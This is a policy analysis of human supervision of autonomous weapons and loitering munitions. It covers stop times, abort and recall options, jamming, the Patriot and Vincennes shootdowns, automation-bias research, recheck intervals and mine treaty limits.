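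Similar weapons from one manufacturer can also differ in how much control the operator has after launch. Defense Mirror's *Precision in the Skies* reports that Israel Aerospace Industries' Harop can fly for nine hours under remote supervision, and its operator can abort a mission. The same company's Harpy searches for radar signals and attacks autonomously. If the Harpy's crew cannot send it a stop command, even an hour's warning would not let them stop an attack.

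### One supervisor and many drones

Measured stop times for one person supervising many armed drones are hard to find in public sources, but simple arithmetic shows how the time needed grows. In the illustrative case, the operator takes 35 seconds to send a stop command. If she has to stop two munitions at once and deals with them in turn, the second stop takes effect after 75 seconds, so a 60-second warning is long enough to stop only one.

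How often this happens depends on how many munitions she supervises. If each finds a possible target at random, about once every 20 minutes on average, then with four munitions there is about an 8 per cent chance that another will find one during the 35 seconds she spends on a match. With sixteen, the chance is about 35 per cent. The real chance would probably be higher, because munitions searching the same valley tend to find the same convoy at the same time.

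A button that stops all sixteen at once brings the time back to 40 seconds, but it also stops any valid attacks. Designers can instead make the munitions attack one at a time. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) discusses reducing the speed or scope of a system's decisions to match what people can supervise, and acknowledges that this makes the technology less valuable. The brigade can accept the delay if the vehicles are parked, but waiting is dangerous if they are about to fire.

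Delay is even more dangerous with a weapon that can strike repeatedly. McFarland warns of "runaway failure" if no person can intervene. Suppose a drone has eight missiles, fires one every five seconds and gives the operator no warning before the first shot. She needs 40 seconds to stop it, but it fires its last missile 35 seconds after the first. A cap of two strikes would prevent the other six even if she did nothing.

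### What each way of stopping leaves behind

Weapon makers use "abort" and "deactivate" loosely, so a buyer needs to know what physically happens after the operator presses the button.

| Method | Effect | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Abort | The munition breaks off one attack | An armed munition in the air, which may select the same target again |
| Recall | The munition flies back and lands | A reusable munition, if it has enough fuel, after a flight with a live warhead |
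| Deactivation | The munition disarms its warhead or stops attacking | Explosives that fall or land somewhere, where someone may find them |
| Self-destruction | The munition explodes away from the target | Fragments, or an unexploded warhead if the mechanism fails |

After an operator aborts an attack, the software has to record which vehicle she rejected. Otherwise the munition may match the same vehicle again on its next circuit, and she will have to stop it again.

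According to the defence magazine FORCE, operators can recover some unused loitering munitions that have enough fuel, but the Harop and the Delilah have no recovery option and destroy themselves when a mission is aborted. An operator who aborts an attack above a village needs to know that such a weapon will still explode. If the nearest empty field is two kilometres away and the munition flies at 100 kilometres an hour, it needs fuel for another 72 seconds to reach it.

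Separating the urgent decision from the rest gives the operator less reason to hesitate. She can first press a control that only breaks off the attack, and then choose between recall, a new search and self-destruction. If she was wrong about the bus, the munition can attack again. With a single button that destroys the munition, a mistaken press would waste it, so she would probably take longer to decide.

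### Links that an enemy can jam, locate or hijack

If jamming blocks the stop command, none of these methods works on demand. The Congressional Research Service notes that armies want autonomous weapons partly for places where communications fail. Armies therefore cannot assume that their operators will always be able to reach the weapons.

Designers can make the munition break off its attack when it stops receiving a regular signal. The time it waits before doing so belongs in the time budget. If jamming begins just as the operator presses stop after 35 seconds, and the munition waits 20 seconds for the signal, it turns away after 58 seconds. A 60-second warning leaves 2 seconds to spare, and a 30-second warning is again too short. A shorter wait is safer for the people in the valley but makes the weapon easier to disable, since a brief interruption would end an attack. Missions that last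 for hours need separate rules for longer losses of contact.

An enemy with direction-finding equipment may also locate an operator who transmits continuously or a munition that sends live video. The crew can place the antenna some distance away. The munition can send video only in the moments after it finds a match for its target, but the operator then gets no warning of anything that happens earlier. A munition with only a receiver transmits nothing and can still accept a stop command, but the operator has to learn from another source of any reason to stop, such as the presence of a bus.

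Hijacking would be worse than jamming if an intruder could choose new targets. Encryption and authentication, which let the munition check who sent a command, reduce the risk. Designers can limit the damage further by making the munition accept only radio commands that reduce the use of force, such as stopping the attack or shrinking the search area. An intruder who broke the encryption could then end the attack but could not redirect it at a school. The brigade could not add a target or extend the area after launch either, but that is a reasonable tradeoff for an attack over inhabited land.

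### When limits set beforehand have to replace the stop

Stopping a weapon can kill the people it is defending. In a hypothetical case, a ship's defences engage 1,000 approaching objects, of which 999 are missiles and one is a friendly aircraft. A supervisor who always saves the aircraft but mistakenly stops the defences in 1 per cent of the missile attacks would let about ten missiles through to save one aircraft. Near a busy airport, where many of the objects would be airliners, the same supervisor could save far more people than she endangered. A test of a stop control therefore has to count mistaken stops as well as late ones.

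Where a person would be too slow or would do more harm than good, limits set beforehand have to provide the protection. *Meaningful human command* (2023) suggests advance control directives, in which people give instructions before a fast action begins. Cook, in *Taming Killer Robots*, proposes judging human control by time, geography and discernment. These factors can partly make up for one another. For example, a ship's crew with no time to veto automatic fire can still restrict it in advance to fast objects approaching through a closed sector, and to periods when an attack is expected.

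Such limits fail if the situation can change faster than people can update them. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021) argues that control over a projectile depends on the time between a decision and its consequences, and on the uncertainties during that time. In the valley, the limits need to cover at least the last 96 seconds, when a slow operator can no longer intervene in time. A closed airfield with a guarded gate can meet that requirement, but a public road cannot, even if mapped carefully, because anyone may drive along it.

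They also fail if a protected object meets the same conditions as a target. A friendly jet flying quickly towards a battery may match the speed and direction set for missiles, so the crew would need either a reliable way to identify aircraft or a sector that friendly pilots never enter. If the crew has neither, and no supervisor could stop a mistaken shot in time, the commander should not switch on automatic fire while friendly aircraft may be nearby.

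## Whether supervisors notice errors and act on them

An operator who needs 40 seconds to intervene and has 60 can stop an attack only if she realises that something is wrong. She may watch the screen and fail to notice a bus, or notice it and assume that the software has allowed for it. Automation bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. In three mistaken shootdowns, crews who had the power to hold fire destroyed friendly or civilian aircraft. Experiments help to explain why, though none puts people under real fire.

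### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On the night of 22 March 2003, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both men aboard. Patriot tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them from the ground. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a radar symbol indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was flying straight at them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which friendly aircraft answer automatically. The Tornado did not reply, probably because its IFF equipment had lost power without warning the pilot. With about one minute to decide, the Patriot crew fired.

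If the Patriot crew had waited, they would probably not have shot down the Tornado. The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry found that the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had taught them to recognise generic threats rather than false alarms. The software's definition of an anti-radiation missile was also very broad, because it covered types from around the world instead of only those Iraq was known to have.

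The crew had little to check the symbol against. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach their headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio. They also lacked the codes for a second IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The board thought a crew with a better picture of the airspace would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. Greater alertness alone would have helped less, because the symbol would still have been wrong.

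Commanders responded by adding a check. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, describes what followed in *Patriot Wars*. Units left the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Then radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile, and the officer directing the battle from battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready". He meant that crews should prepare, but in automatic mode a ready launcher fires by itself, and the first available one did. The interceptor found no ballistic missile, locked onto a US Navy F/A-18 instead and killed its pilot.

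Hawley thinks the officer either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. The extra step gave the officer a real chance to prevent the shot, but the officer misunderstood what it did. The equivalent for the brigade's munition would be an operator who presses "resume" to get her video back and so permits an attack.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriot engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, probably all successfully, in a war with some 41,000 coalition flights. Patriot units also engaged two friendly aircraft, which made up 18 per cent of their eleven engagements. The two aircraft amount to only about one in 20,500 coalition flights, but a crew about to fire needs the 18 per cent figure, because it concerns the moments when the system reports a threat.

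The board concluded that Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack but not airspace with many friendly aircraft, and recommended giving operators more control. It also found that the encrypted mode of the identification friend or foe (IFF) system had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Automation was not the only source of mistaken identity, since in a third incident the pilot of an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery, believing it was an enemy missile site.

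### The Vincennes: a correct computer and a mistaken crew

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) compared tapes from the ship's Aegis air-defence system with what the crew believed. The system had recorded an aircraft climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian code, but the crew thought an Iranian F-14 fighter was diving at them.

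Their belief that the airliner was an F-14 began with a misdirected identification friend or foe (IFF) signal. The identification supervisor selected the airliner as it took off but left his interrogator aimed near the airfield for almost 90 seconds, where it probably picked up a code from a military aircraft on the ground. The code matched one that Iranian F-14s used, and he told the rest of the team it was an F-14. The ship's main system never recorded that code for the airliner.

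About 20 to 30 seconds before the captain decided to fire, the tactical information coordinator began reporting that the aircraft was losing height. Several of his colleagues later remembered the same thing.

| Airliner's distance from the ship | Altitude in the ship's system | Altitude one crew member recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 25 nautical miles | 8,400 ft | 12,000 ft |
| 15 nautical miles | 11,000 ft | 7,700 ft |
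| 10 nautical miles, at launch | 12,950 ft | 7,800 ft |
| 8 nautical miles, at impact | 13,500 ft | 7,000 ft |

The last column combines different people's memories and does not establish what each person saw at the time. The investigators traced one recollection of 7,800 feet to the airliner's altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit, as it fell. But the spoken reports of a descent came before the launch, when the screens showed a climb.

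A navy medical team called in by the investigators offered "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, meaning that people who are convinced an attack is under way may unconsciously fit new information to that belief. The crew had reason to expect an attack. They were in a gun battle with Iranian boats, intelligence had warned of trouble around the Fourth of July, and the unknown aircraft did not answer repeated radio warnings.

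Captain Rogers knew about the aircraft for roughly 3 minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire, but he spent most of that time dealing with the boats. General Crist, who headed the regional command, judged that Rogers really had less than a minute to decide. Rogers relied on his air-warfare adviser. The adviser said he "had no reason to doubt" the colleagues who reported that the aircraft was descending, and he did not check the console in front of him, which showed it climbing.

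One officer jumped up and told the captain, correctly, that the aircraft might be a commercial flight. The captain raised a hand to acknowledge this, but the team went on treating the aircraft as an F-14. On a nearby frigate, USS Sides, the captain judged the same aircraft not to be a threat and turned to another contact. The published timeline does not show him telling the Vincennes.

These events are nearly the reverse of automation bias. The investigators thought that Captain Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's computer. Training that only taught operators to distrust software might have saved the Tornado, but it would not have saved the airliner. Operators need to check the software's output against other evidence, and their colleagues' reports against the software's output.

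General Crist and Admiral Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. Crist thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. Crowe thought this one report was unlikely to have settled the issue, because the aircraft was still approaching and could have attacked from its actual height. If Crowe was right, a correct altitude on the main screen might not have saved the passengers.

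### How far the accidents apply to newer weapons

Patriot and Aegis differed from the brigade's munition in ways that affect supervision. Their crews saw radar symbols and numbers, and believed that something was about to hit them. The brigade's operator sees video, several kilometres from the valley, and loses only a strike if she waits, so she may find it easier to stop an attack. But she may also pay less attention, because nothing threatens her when the munition picks the wrong vehicle. The older systems also followed rules that engineers had written, while newer recognition software may fail for reasons nobody has listed.

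Accident records are also limited because inquiries begin only after supervision has failed, and better data on each accident cannot change that. If crews caught nine out of ten of a system's errors, the public record would consist mainly of the errors they missed. The shootdowns therefore show how supervisors fail, but only recorded near misses or experiments can show how often supervisors catch errors.

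### Experiments on accepting advice

Some of the earliest relevant experiments concerned the Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile that controllers can redirect in flight. Researchers designing its control screen tested a simple prototype that helped people choose missiles for new targets. People did not necessarily perform better with more automation, and the test showed a potential for automation bias. In related work on planning Tomahawk strikes, people used the automated aid significantly more often under time pressure but did not clearly change how they solved the problem.

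Mary Cummings, who worked on the Tomahawk missile's interface, argues in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (2006) that decision support systems are particularly vulnerable to accountability problems. A controller who sees a recommendation as the computer's choice may feel less responsible for checking it. The Tomahawk tests resemble a weapon operator's task more closely than most experiments do, but a rough prototype in a laboratory cannot reproduce fear, fatigue or an enemy trying to deceive the software.

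In Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn's survey experiment, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), 9,000 adults in nine countries tried to identify aircraft. They first answered alone. Most then received a suggestion and could change their answer. The researchers described the source of the suggestion as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, with more or less testing or training. A control group received no suggestion.

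People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to the algorithm's advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most inclined to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short introductory course could therefore move a wary army recruit into the group that trusts the algorithm too readily.

The survey's size makes its comparison between groups credible. However, its participants read a description of how well the algorithm had been tested rather than working with it for months, and their wrong answers hurt nobody. The experiment can therefore show who tends to change their mind after receiving advice, but not how often a trained operator will approve a bad strike.

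More recent military evidence changes the picture only slightly. The 2026 West Point survey suggests that future officers may judge an algorithm's advice better than the general public does. Published figures on how often military staff reject wrong recommendations from AI targeting systems are hard to find, though the armies that use these systems could count the rejections.

### Watching for hours, then taking over

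Approving a recommendation gives the operator something to do, but if the munition searches for two hours and attacks unless she objects, she mostly waits. After the Patriot shootdowns, Major General Michael Vane described the problem to the Army Research Laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

Psychologists have studied how well people monitoring a display notice rare events since the Second World War, when the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators missed submarines. Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a blank dial in small, regular steps for two hours and report when it occasionally made a double step. They missed about one in six double steps in the first half-hour and about one in four after that. Most of the decline occurred early, so replacing an operator after two hours would be too late to prevent it.

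Watching the dial was duller than watching a live video feed, and nobody's life depended on it. A soldier watching for a bus full of civilians will probably try harder. But her task is also harder, because she must recognise many kinds of problem, including some she has never seen. Hawley considers it unrealistic to expect people to stay highly vigilant while supervising an automated system. He adds that people who have stopped controlling a system directly notice abnormal situations later and take longer to respond.

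Research on automated cars suggests how widely such delays can vary. In a simulator study at the University of Southampton, 26 drivers who were asked to take back control in non-urgent situations took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to do so. A system that allowed only as much time as the fastest driver needed would have left the slowest more than 20 seconds short.

These times do not transfer directly to a weapon, because a driver has to put her hands on the wheel and regain a feel for the road, while a weapon operator may only have to press a button. The simulator also alerted drivers when they needed to take over, whereas the brigade's operator gets no alert when the software has overlooked the bus. Takeover studies are therefore most useful for estimating how long people need after an alarm, and they are of little use for judging whether people notice a problem without one.

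### Supervising a hundred robots

The best-known field evidence on large swarms appears at first to contradict these warnings. In the OFFSET programme, run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, one commander directed a swarm of up to 100 robots of different kinds. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (2023) concludes that one person can, because the commander completed the missions, often in difficult conditions.

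The researchers estimated the commander's workload with an algorithm that combined five components. The estimate frequently crossed the threshold for overload, so completing the mission was not evidence that the commander had attention to spare.

Earlier experiments had been less encouraging. Julie Adams, one of the researchers, told IEEE Spectrum that as people supervised more ground robots, their workload rose and overall performance often fell. She noted that aerial vehicles often meet fewer physical obstacles than ground robots, which have to handle things like kerbs. Part of the difference in results may therefore come from how often a robot gets stuck and needs help.

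For a weapon, the type of supervision matters more than the number of robots. A commander can send twenty drones to search a street with one order, but she has to check each possible target separately. If she divided an hour equally among 100 robots, each would get 36 seconds, which is less than the 40 seconds the brigade's operator needs to stop one attack. Her attention would also have to fall on each robot at the right time.

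The trials support the claim that one person can direct a large swarm towards a goal. They measured mission success and workload, so they do not establish how many wrong targets a commander would have caught if each robot had been able to attack.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Training is the most common response to these failures. After 2003 the US Army accepted that Patriot was not always right, added incidents like the shootdowns to its courses and taught crews to question the system's classifications. But Hawley reports that similar errors occurred in later tests of software upgrades, particularly when events did not follow the script. He blames short courses, rote drills and the army's habit of moving people to other jobs before they become proficient.

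This is weak evidence against training in general, because he does not compare error rates before and after the change. It does suggest that practising known accidents prepares crews poorly for new ones. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, by the Georgetown think tank CSET, finds that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained users such as pilots. Laboratory studies of automated aids have also found complacency at both lower and higher degrees of automation, so automating only part of a task does not guarantee that people will check the rest.

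Giving each person fewer systems has better support, at least as a way to reduce workload. It might have helped on the Vincennes, where the captain was dealing with boats, a helicopter, a patrol aircraft and a jammed gun as well as the airliner. But the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado made its mistake with only one track to assess. Supervising fewer systems gives an operator more time to examine the information about each one, but does not improve that information. It also removes much of the saving in personnel that makes swarms attractive.

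#### Forced checks

A forced check makes someone do something before the weapon can fire. Keeping the launchers on standby was such a check, and it failed its first serious test when the F/A-18 was shot down. After that incident, the US Air Force took away the Patriot units' authority to engage, even in self-defence. No more friendly aircraft were shot down in that campaign, but there were also no more Patriot launches or Iraqi missiles, so it is impossible to tell whether the stricter rule would have caught an error or let a real missile through.

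A second person helps most if she judges the evidence independently. Suppose two operators each catch 70 per cent of wrong targets. If their mistakes are independent, only 9 per cent of wrong targets will get past both. If the second accepts whatever the first says, 30 per cent will still get past them, and the check will only add delay. On the Vincennes, three other members of the watch supported the report that the airliner was descending, but Admiral Crowe noted that it was unclear whether they had reached that conclusion independently.

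A useful check would therefore have people reread the data. For example, a rule could have required the adviser to read the altitude aloud from his own console twice, several seconds apart, before anyone fired. This would have taken little time and exposed the contradiction. The investigation suggests why this might have worked, but it did not test such a procedure.

#### Seeded test errors

Supervisors of a good weapon rarely see an error, and people are more likely to miss things that are rare. The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues showed this in 2005 with a simplified version of baggage screening. People missed 7 per cent of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did.

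An army can show operators errors more often by inserting false matches into the video, as airports add images of weapons to baggage X-rays. This also measures operators' performance continuously, which an accident record cannot do. An operator who saw two test errors a week would take about seven months to make the 59 consecutive correct rejections that support a detection rate of at least 95 per cent.

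The risk of seeding fake errors is that an operator will be busy rejecting one when a real problem appears, or will assume that a real bus is part of a test. Armies should therefore seed them in exercises and during flights with a disarmed warhead. Baggage screeners work in a quiet room with a still picture, so seeding could help a weapon crew less than it helps them. Most of the other remedies have less support than seeding, which has a plausible mechanism and good evidence from a similar task.

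#### Authority to refuse

An operator also needs permission to stop an attack without asking anyone, and confidence that her superiors won't punish her for a reasonable mistake. The Tornado case supports this, since waiting would probably have saved the aircraft. But the Vincennes case shows that the authority to wait has limits. Captain Rogers used that authority to hold fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away, although his adviser wanted to shoot, because he had detected no radar signals from it. At the aircraft's speed, this gained him less than two minutes, during which he received the false reports that it was descending.

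His rules of engagement also made it hard to wait. A year earlier, Iraqi missiles had hit the frigate USS Stark and killed 37 sailors, and the Americans then revised the rules to stress that captains could respond before being shot at. A commander may lose his ship if he hesitates over a real missile, and he may keep his career even if he fires at an airliner in good faith. Formal authority to refuse will have little effect if every other incentive favours shooting.

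No experiment discussed here compares crews that have this authority with crews that lack it. Armies could run that comparison in a simulator, counting wrongly stopped attacks as well as mistaken strikes.

### Whether supervision mainly shifts the blame

If people are this unreliable as monitors, a state might keep an operator mainly so that someone can take the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", because the operator absorbs the responsibility for a failure of the whole system, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. The operator has to explain why she did not stop the weapon in time, while the manufacturer can say that the weapon worked and the commander can say that it had a supervisor.

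The US military has sometimes blamed operators after accidents. The navy first blamed the crew when the destroyer USS John McCain collided with an oil tanker in 2017, killing ten sailors. *Machine Failing* (2024) recounts that later investigations pointed to problems with the navigation software. After the F/A-18 shootdown, an army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who had ordered the launchers to ready, because he had not aborted the interceptor in flight. Hawley considered this unwarranted hindsight because the crews had done what the army trained them to do. He also observes that developers claim to meet the American requirement for "positive human control" with little more than "a warm body" at the controls.

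Official inquiries do not always blame the operator, however. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found no negligence by the crew that shot down the Tornado. General Crist sent the Vincennes's air-warfare adviser a letter of censure, but the Secretary of Defense had it withdrawn. The inquiry held Iran partly responsible for letting an airliner fly into a battle, and Admiral Crowe held Iran principally responsible. These cases point to a different danger, which is that when a crew follows its training and the software meets its specification, the people who chose the training and the specification may never have to answer for the result.

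Supervisors can prevent some wrong strikes, so the argument about blame also goes too far if it implies that they achieve nothing. Suppose an operator did as well as the Australian students with the basic display, who rejected 72 per cent of wrong matches and accepted 86 per cent of correct ones. In the valley where the looser threshold produced an average of eight false matches and 3.8 correct ones, she would let through about two false matches instead of eight and reject about one correct match in seven. The students were not under fire, so an operator in combat might do much worse. But even if she caught only half as many false matches, she would prevent about three wrong strikes.

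An army can test whether a supervisor prevents wrong strikes by running the same realistic drills with and without her and comparing the number of wrong strikes. If she prevents a substantial share of them, she is an imperfect safeguard. If the numbers barely differ, the army should assess the weapon as unsupervised, tighten the limits it sets before activation, and stop holding her responsible for errors that the drills show she cannot catch.

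## When hours or days pass between activation and attack

An operator can reject a wrong match only if she sees it and can still reach the weapon. An operator whose munition lost its radio link five hours ago can do neither. No one can call off a mine that has lain on the seabed for months. In both cases, so much time passes between activation and the use of force that the facts behind the decision to attack may no longer be true.

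Hours or days can pass between activation and attack with several kinds of weapon. Some loitering munitions fly for many hours, and the Israeli Harop can fly for nine. Underwater weapons are mostly out of contact, because seawater absorbs radio waves, and sound carries messages slowly and not very far. The US Navy's CAPTOR, which entered service in 1979, was a capsule moored to the sea floor that released a torpedo when its sensors detected the sound of a submarine. On land, Russia's POM-3 mine lies in place until it detects the vibration of footsteps. A drone that keeps attacking after it loses its communications link is a different case, because its crew meant to supervise it and no longer can.

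The ICRC warned in 2019 that the consequences of using an autonomous weapon become harder to predict as it gains more freedom in time and space.

### What goes out of date

Suppose the brigade replaces its two-hour munition with one that can search the valley for 24 hours, and activates it at six in the evening.

The staff's knowledge of who is in the valley will probably go out of date first. The road is empty at six, but a school bus uses it at eight the next morning.

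The military need can also disappear. Another unit may destroy most of the air-defence vehicles at midnight, or the aircraft they threatened may finish their mission. A strike on the last vehicle would then bring little military advantage, so civilian harm that would have been proportionate in the evening could be excessive by morning, even with the same people nearby. A ceasefire may begin, or the brigade's own soldiers may enter the valley beneath a weapon that their headquarters can't recall.

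The target itself may stop being a military objective, as a bus does when it returns to civilian use. The ICRC has proposed allowing attacks only on objects that are military by nature, which would make this much less likely, but the crew of an air-defence vehicle can still surrender beside it.

The operators' attention also fades. Replacing them every half-hour helps, but a 24-hour mission then has 47 handovers. If each carried a 1 per cent chance that someone forgot to pass on an important warning, such as why the staff were worried about the bus, the chance of this happening at least once would be 38 per cent.

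### A model for setting the interval between checks

A simple model can help the staff decide how long they may rely on what they know. All its numbers are illustrative. Count as relevant any change that would make the commander reconsider the attack, and assume that such changes happen at random, on average once every 12 hours. Each minute then carries a chance of about 1 in 720. The chance that 60 minutes in a row pass without a change is (719/720)^60, or 92 per cent. For any number of hours t since the last check, the general formula is

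P(nothing has changed) = e^(−t/12)

| Hours since the last check | Chance that nothing relevant has changed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 92% |
| 2 | 85% |
| 6 | 61% |
| 12 | 37% |
| 24 | 14% |

To find the longest acceptable interval, the staff can turn the formula round:

t = −12 × ln(P)

To be 95 per cent sure that nothing has changed, the commander needs someone to recheck the valley every 37 minutes. For 90 per cent the interval is 76 minutes, and for 99 per cent it is 7 minutes. When the accepted risk is small, the interval is roughly that risk multiplied by the average time between changes. With an average of 12 hours, a 5 per cent risk gives about 36 minutes.

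Time is counted from the last observation of the valley, which may be well before activation. If the drone pictures were already three hours old when the brigade activated the munition, the chance that they were still accurate was only 78 per cent before the search began. Time spent studying new pictures also counts, so if that takes 15 minutes, a 37-minute interval leaves the munition only 22 minutes.

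If the munition is equally likely to strike at any moment of its 24 hours and nobody rechecks, there is a 57 per cent chance that something relevant has changed by the time it strikes. Perfect hourly checks, with a recall whenever one finds a change, reduce that chance to 4 per cent.

Real checks miss some changes. If each check has an independent 30 per cent chance of missing a change, the risk just before the next check rises from 8 per cent to about 11, because a later check usually finds what an earlier one missed. The risk is much higher if 30 per cent of changes are invisible from the air, such as a family moving into a cellar. Repeated flights never find those changes, and the chance that at least one has happened after 24 hours is 45 per cent. The staff would need a different source, such as a patrol or a telephone call to the village.

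The brigade would have to estimate the 12-hour average, for example by watching the valley for ten days and counting the relevant changes. If it counted 20, the average would be 12 hours, but with so few events the true average could plausibly be anywhere from about 8 to 20 hours. A cautious commander would use 8 hours and recheck about every 25 minutes.

A single average also hides the daily pattern. If changes come on average every 48 hours at night but every 4 hours by day, the 95 per cent interval is about two and a half hours at night and 12 minutes by day. An expiry time just before dawn would therefore be more useful than one at an arbitrary hour of the morning.

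The model can also be used to find which restrictions help most. Suppose the people present change every 24 hours on average, and the military need and the target's status each change every 48 hours. If the changes are independent, their rates add up to one change every 12 hours. If the target profile excluded everything whose status might change, the average time between changes would rise to 16 hours, and the interval would rise from 37 to 49 minutes. The gain is modest because people would still arrive and the military need could still lapse.

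These percentages measure how out of date the commander's judgement may be, not the chance of an unlawful strike. A bus may arrive and leave before the munition finds anything to attack, so in this respect the model overstates the danger on long missions. But it cannot account for an enemy who learns the schedule and moves civilians or vehicles just after each check.

### Safeguards with and without contact

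| Safeguard | Contact needed | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Renewed authorisation | At set times | Staff renew it without looking at the valley again |
| Recall | Whenever someone needs to stop the attack | Jamming or water blocks the command, or the weapon lacks fuel to return |
| Standing down when the link fails | None | An enemy triggers it by jamming, or the designer makes the weapon wait too long |
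| Expiry | None | The timer fails, or staff set it too late |
| Self-deactivation | None | The component that should run down lasts longer than expected, and live explosive remains |

Renewed authorisation is the most useful of these over a long search. The munition has permission to attack for a limited time, and the permission expires unless someone renews it. If no one does, because the operator has fallen asleep or the headquarters is under fire, the munition stops attacking when the time runs out. This is also easier for people to sustain than a 24-hour watch, because someone has to concentrate on the valley only at known times.

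However, renewing permission is a useful check only if the officer has current information. An officer who presses "renew" every 37 minutes without new pictures resets the munition's timer without learning anything about the bus. Software could block renewal until someone has loaded a recent image and confirmed having examined it, though an officer could still confirm without looking.

Norway wanted the GGE to restore the cap on engagements. On long missions, that cap needs a time limit as well, because a munition that has searched for 20 hours without striking anything has not used any of its permitted engagements, but its users' knowledge is 20 hours old.

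Recall works well for a weapon with a reliable link because staff can act on news that arrives between scheduled checks. It does not help when they cannot reach the weapon.

Designers then have to decide what the weapon does when it loses contact. It can carry on, attack only a target that a person has already confirmed, circle without attacking, fly home or destroy itself. According to the United Nations transcript, China's delegate said some small systems deactivate automatically once disconnected. Automatic deactivation is the safest choice for civilians in many places, but it lets an enemy use a cheap jammer to disable the weapon.

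Tying the link-loss rule to the authorisation avoids part of this problem. Suppose the staff checked the valley at 10:00 and allowed attacks until 10:37. If jamming cuts the link at 10:20, the munition may continue for the remaining 17 minutes and then has to stop, even if the link is still down. A short interruption therefore does not end the mission, but nobody can stop the munition while the link is down. Near a village, the brigade could choose to have it stand down as soon as the link is lost.

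Finland's delegate said that every weapon has a point of no return after which people cannot abort an attack, but that an autonomous system's onboard intelligence can abort at any point of the authorised operation. This helps if the munition's camera captures a bus and its software recognises it, but not if the reason to stop is something the camera cannot show, such as a ceasefire.

An expiry time works without a communications link or good recognition software. It limits how old the users' knowledge can become, and the model gives a way to choose it. But the countdown has to start at the last check and use a clock that jamming cannot reset, so a munition that gets the time from satellite signals also needs an internal clock.

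For an underwater vehicle, the designer can combine these measures. The vehicle could surface at set times, raise an antenna and request fresh authorisation. Without it, the vehicle would stay disarmed and return home. Surfacing exposes the vehicle to radar, so its navy will want long intervals. Long intervals may be defensible in a closed area where only warships sail. If relevant changes came on average every 1,000 hours, the 95 per cent interval would be about 51 hours. In a busy fishing ground it could be minutes, which would be too short for any submerged vehicle.

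### The numbers in the mine treaties

Governments have dealt before with weapons that stay active after their users' knowledge is out of date, and in two treaties they set figures. Ukraine's delegate told the GGE that part of its list of control measures had parallels in the Hague Conventions of 1907. The eighth of these conventions deals with naval mines, which both sides had laid off the Chinese coast during the Russo-Japanese War of 1904 and 1905. China told the conference that 500 to 600 of its people had since died when their boats struck mines still adrift.

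Hague Convention VIII prohibits unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within one hour after the person who laid them loses control of them. Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes must do so if they miss. Loss of control is also the relevant starting point for a disconnected drone. In the 12-hour model, information that was current when control ended would still be correct an hour later in 92 per cent of cases.

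The convention also set no deadline for states that did not yet own such mines to convert their stocks. They promised only to do so "as soon as possible", so a navy could keep using the old ones for years and still claim to comply.

Amended Protocol II to the CCW (1996) sets stricter technical standards for anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter from a distance. No more than 10 per cent of activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days, and a backup must ensure that no more than 1 in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days. If the two mechanisms fail independently and the first only just meets its standard, the backup may fail in at most 1 in 100 of the mines that do not destroy themselves.

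The backup is usually a battery that runs down. This is good engineering because the mine's fuse needs electricity to fire. If the battery dies early, the self-destruct mechanism may fail, but the fuse will too. The explosive remains, however, and could still injure a child who picks it up or a farmer who burns it.

Thirty and 120 days are far too long for users to rely on old information. In the valley, almost nothing the staff knew at activation would still be certain after a month. But self-destruction is only one of the protocol's safeguards. The protocol also requires armies to record where mines are and, when circumstances permit, to warn civilians of scattered mines that may affect them. Hand-laid anti-personnel mines without these mechanisms must be inside a marked, fenced area that soldiers monitor. Certain mines that spray fragments in one direction are exempt for at most 72 hours,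 and only if the unit that placed them stays close and keeps civilians out.

The longer a weapon may wait, the more the protocol relies on physically separating it from civilians. Users of a flying munition cannot fence it in or mark its search area with warning signs that civilians can see, so they have fewer ways to compensate for a long wait than a unit with a minefield does.

Many states later concluded that self-destruction was not good enough for anti-personnel mines, and the 1997 treaty banning them makes no exception for mines that destroy themselves on time. In 2025 and 2026, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the treaty because they feared a Russian attack.

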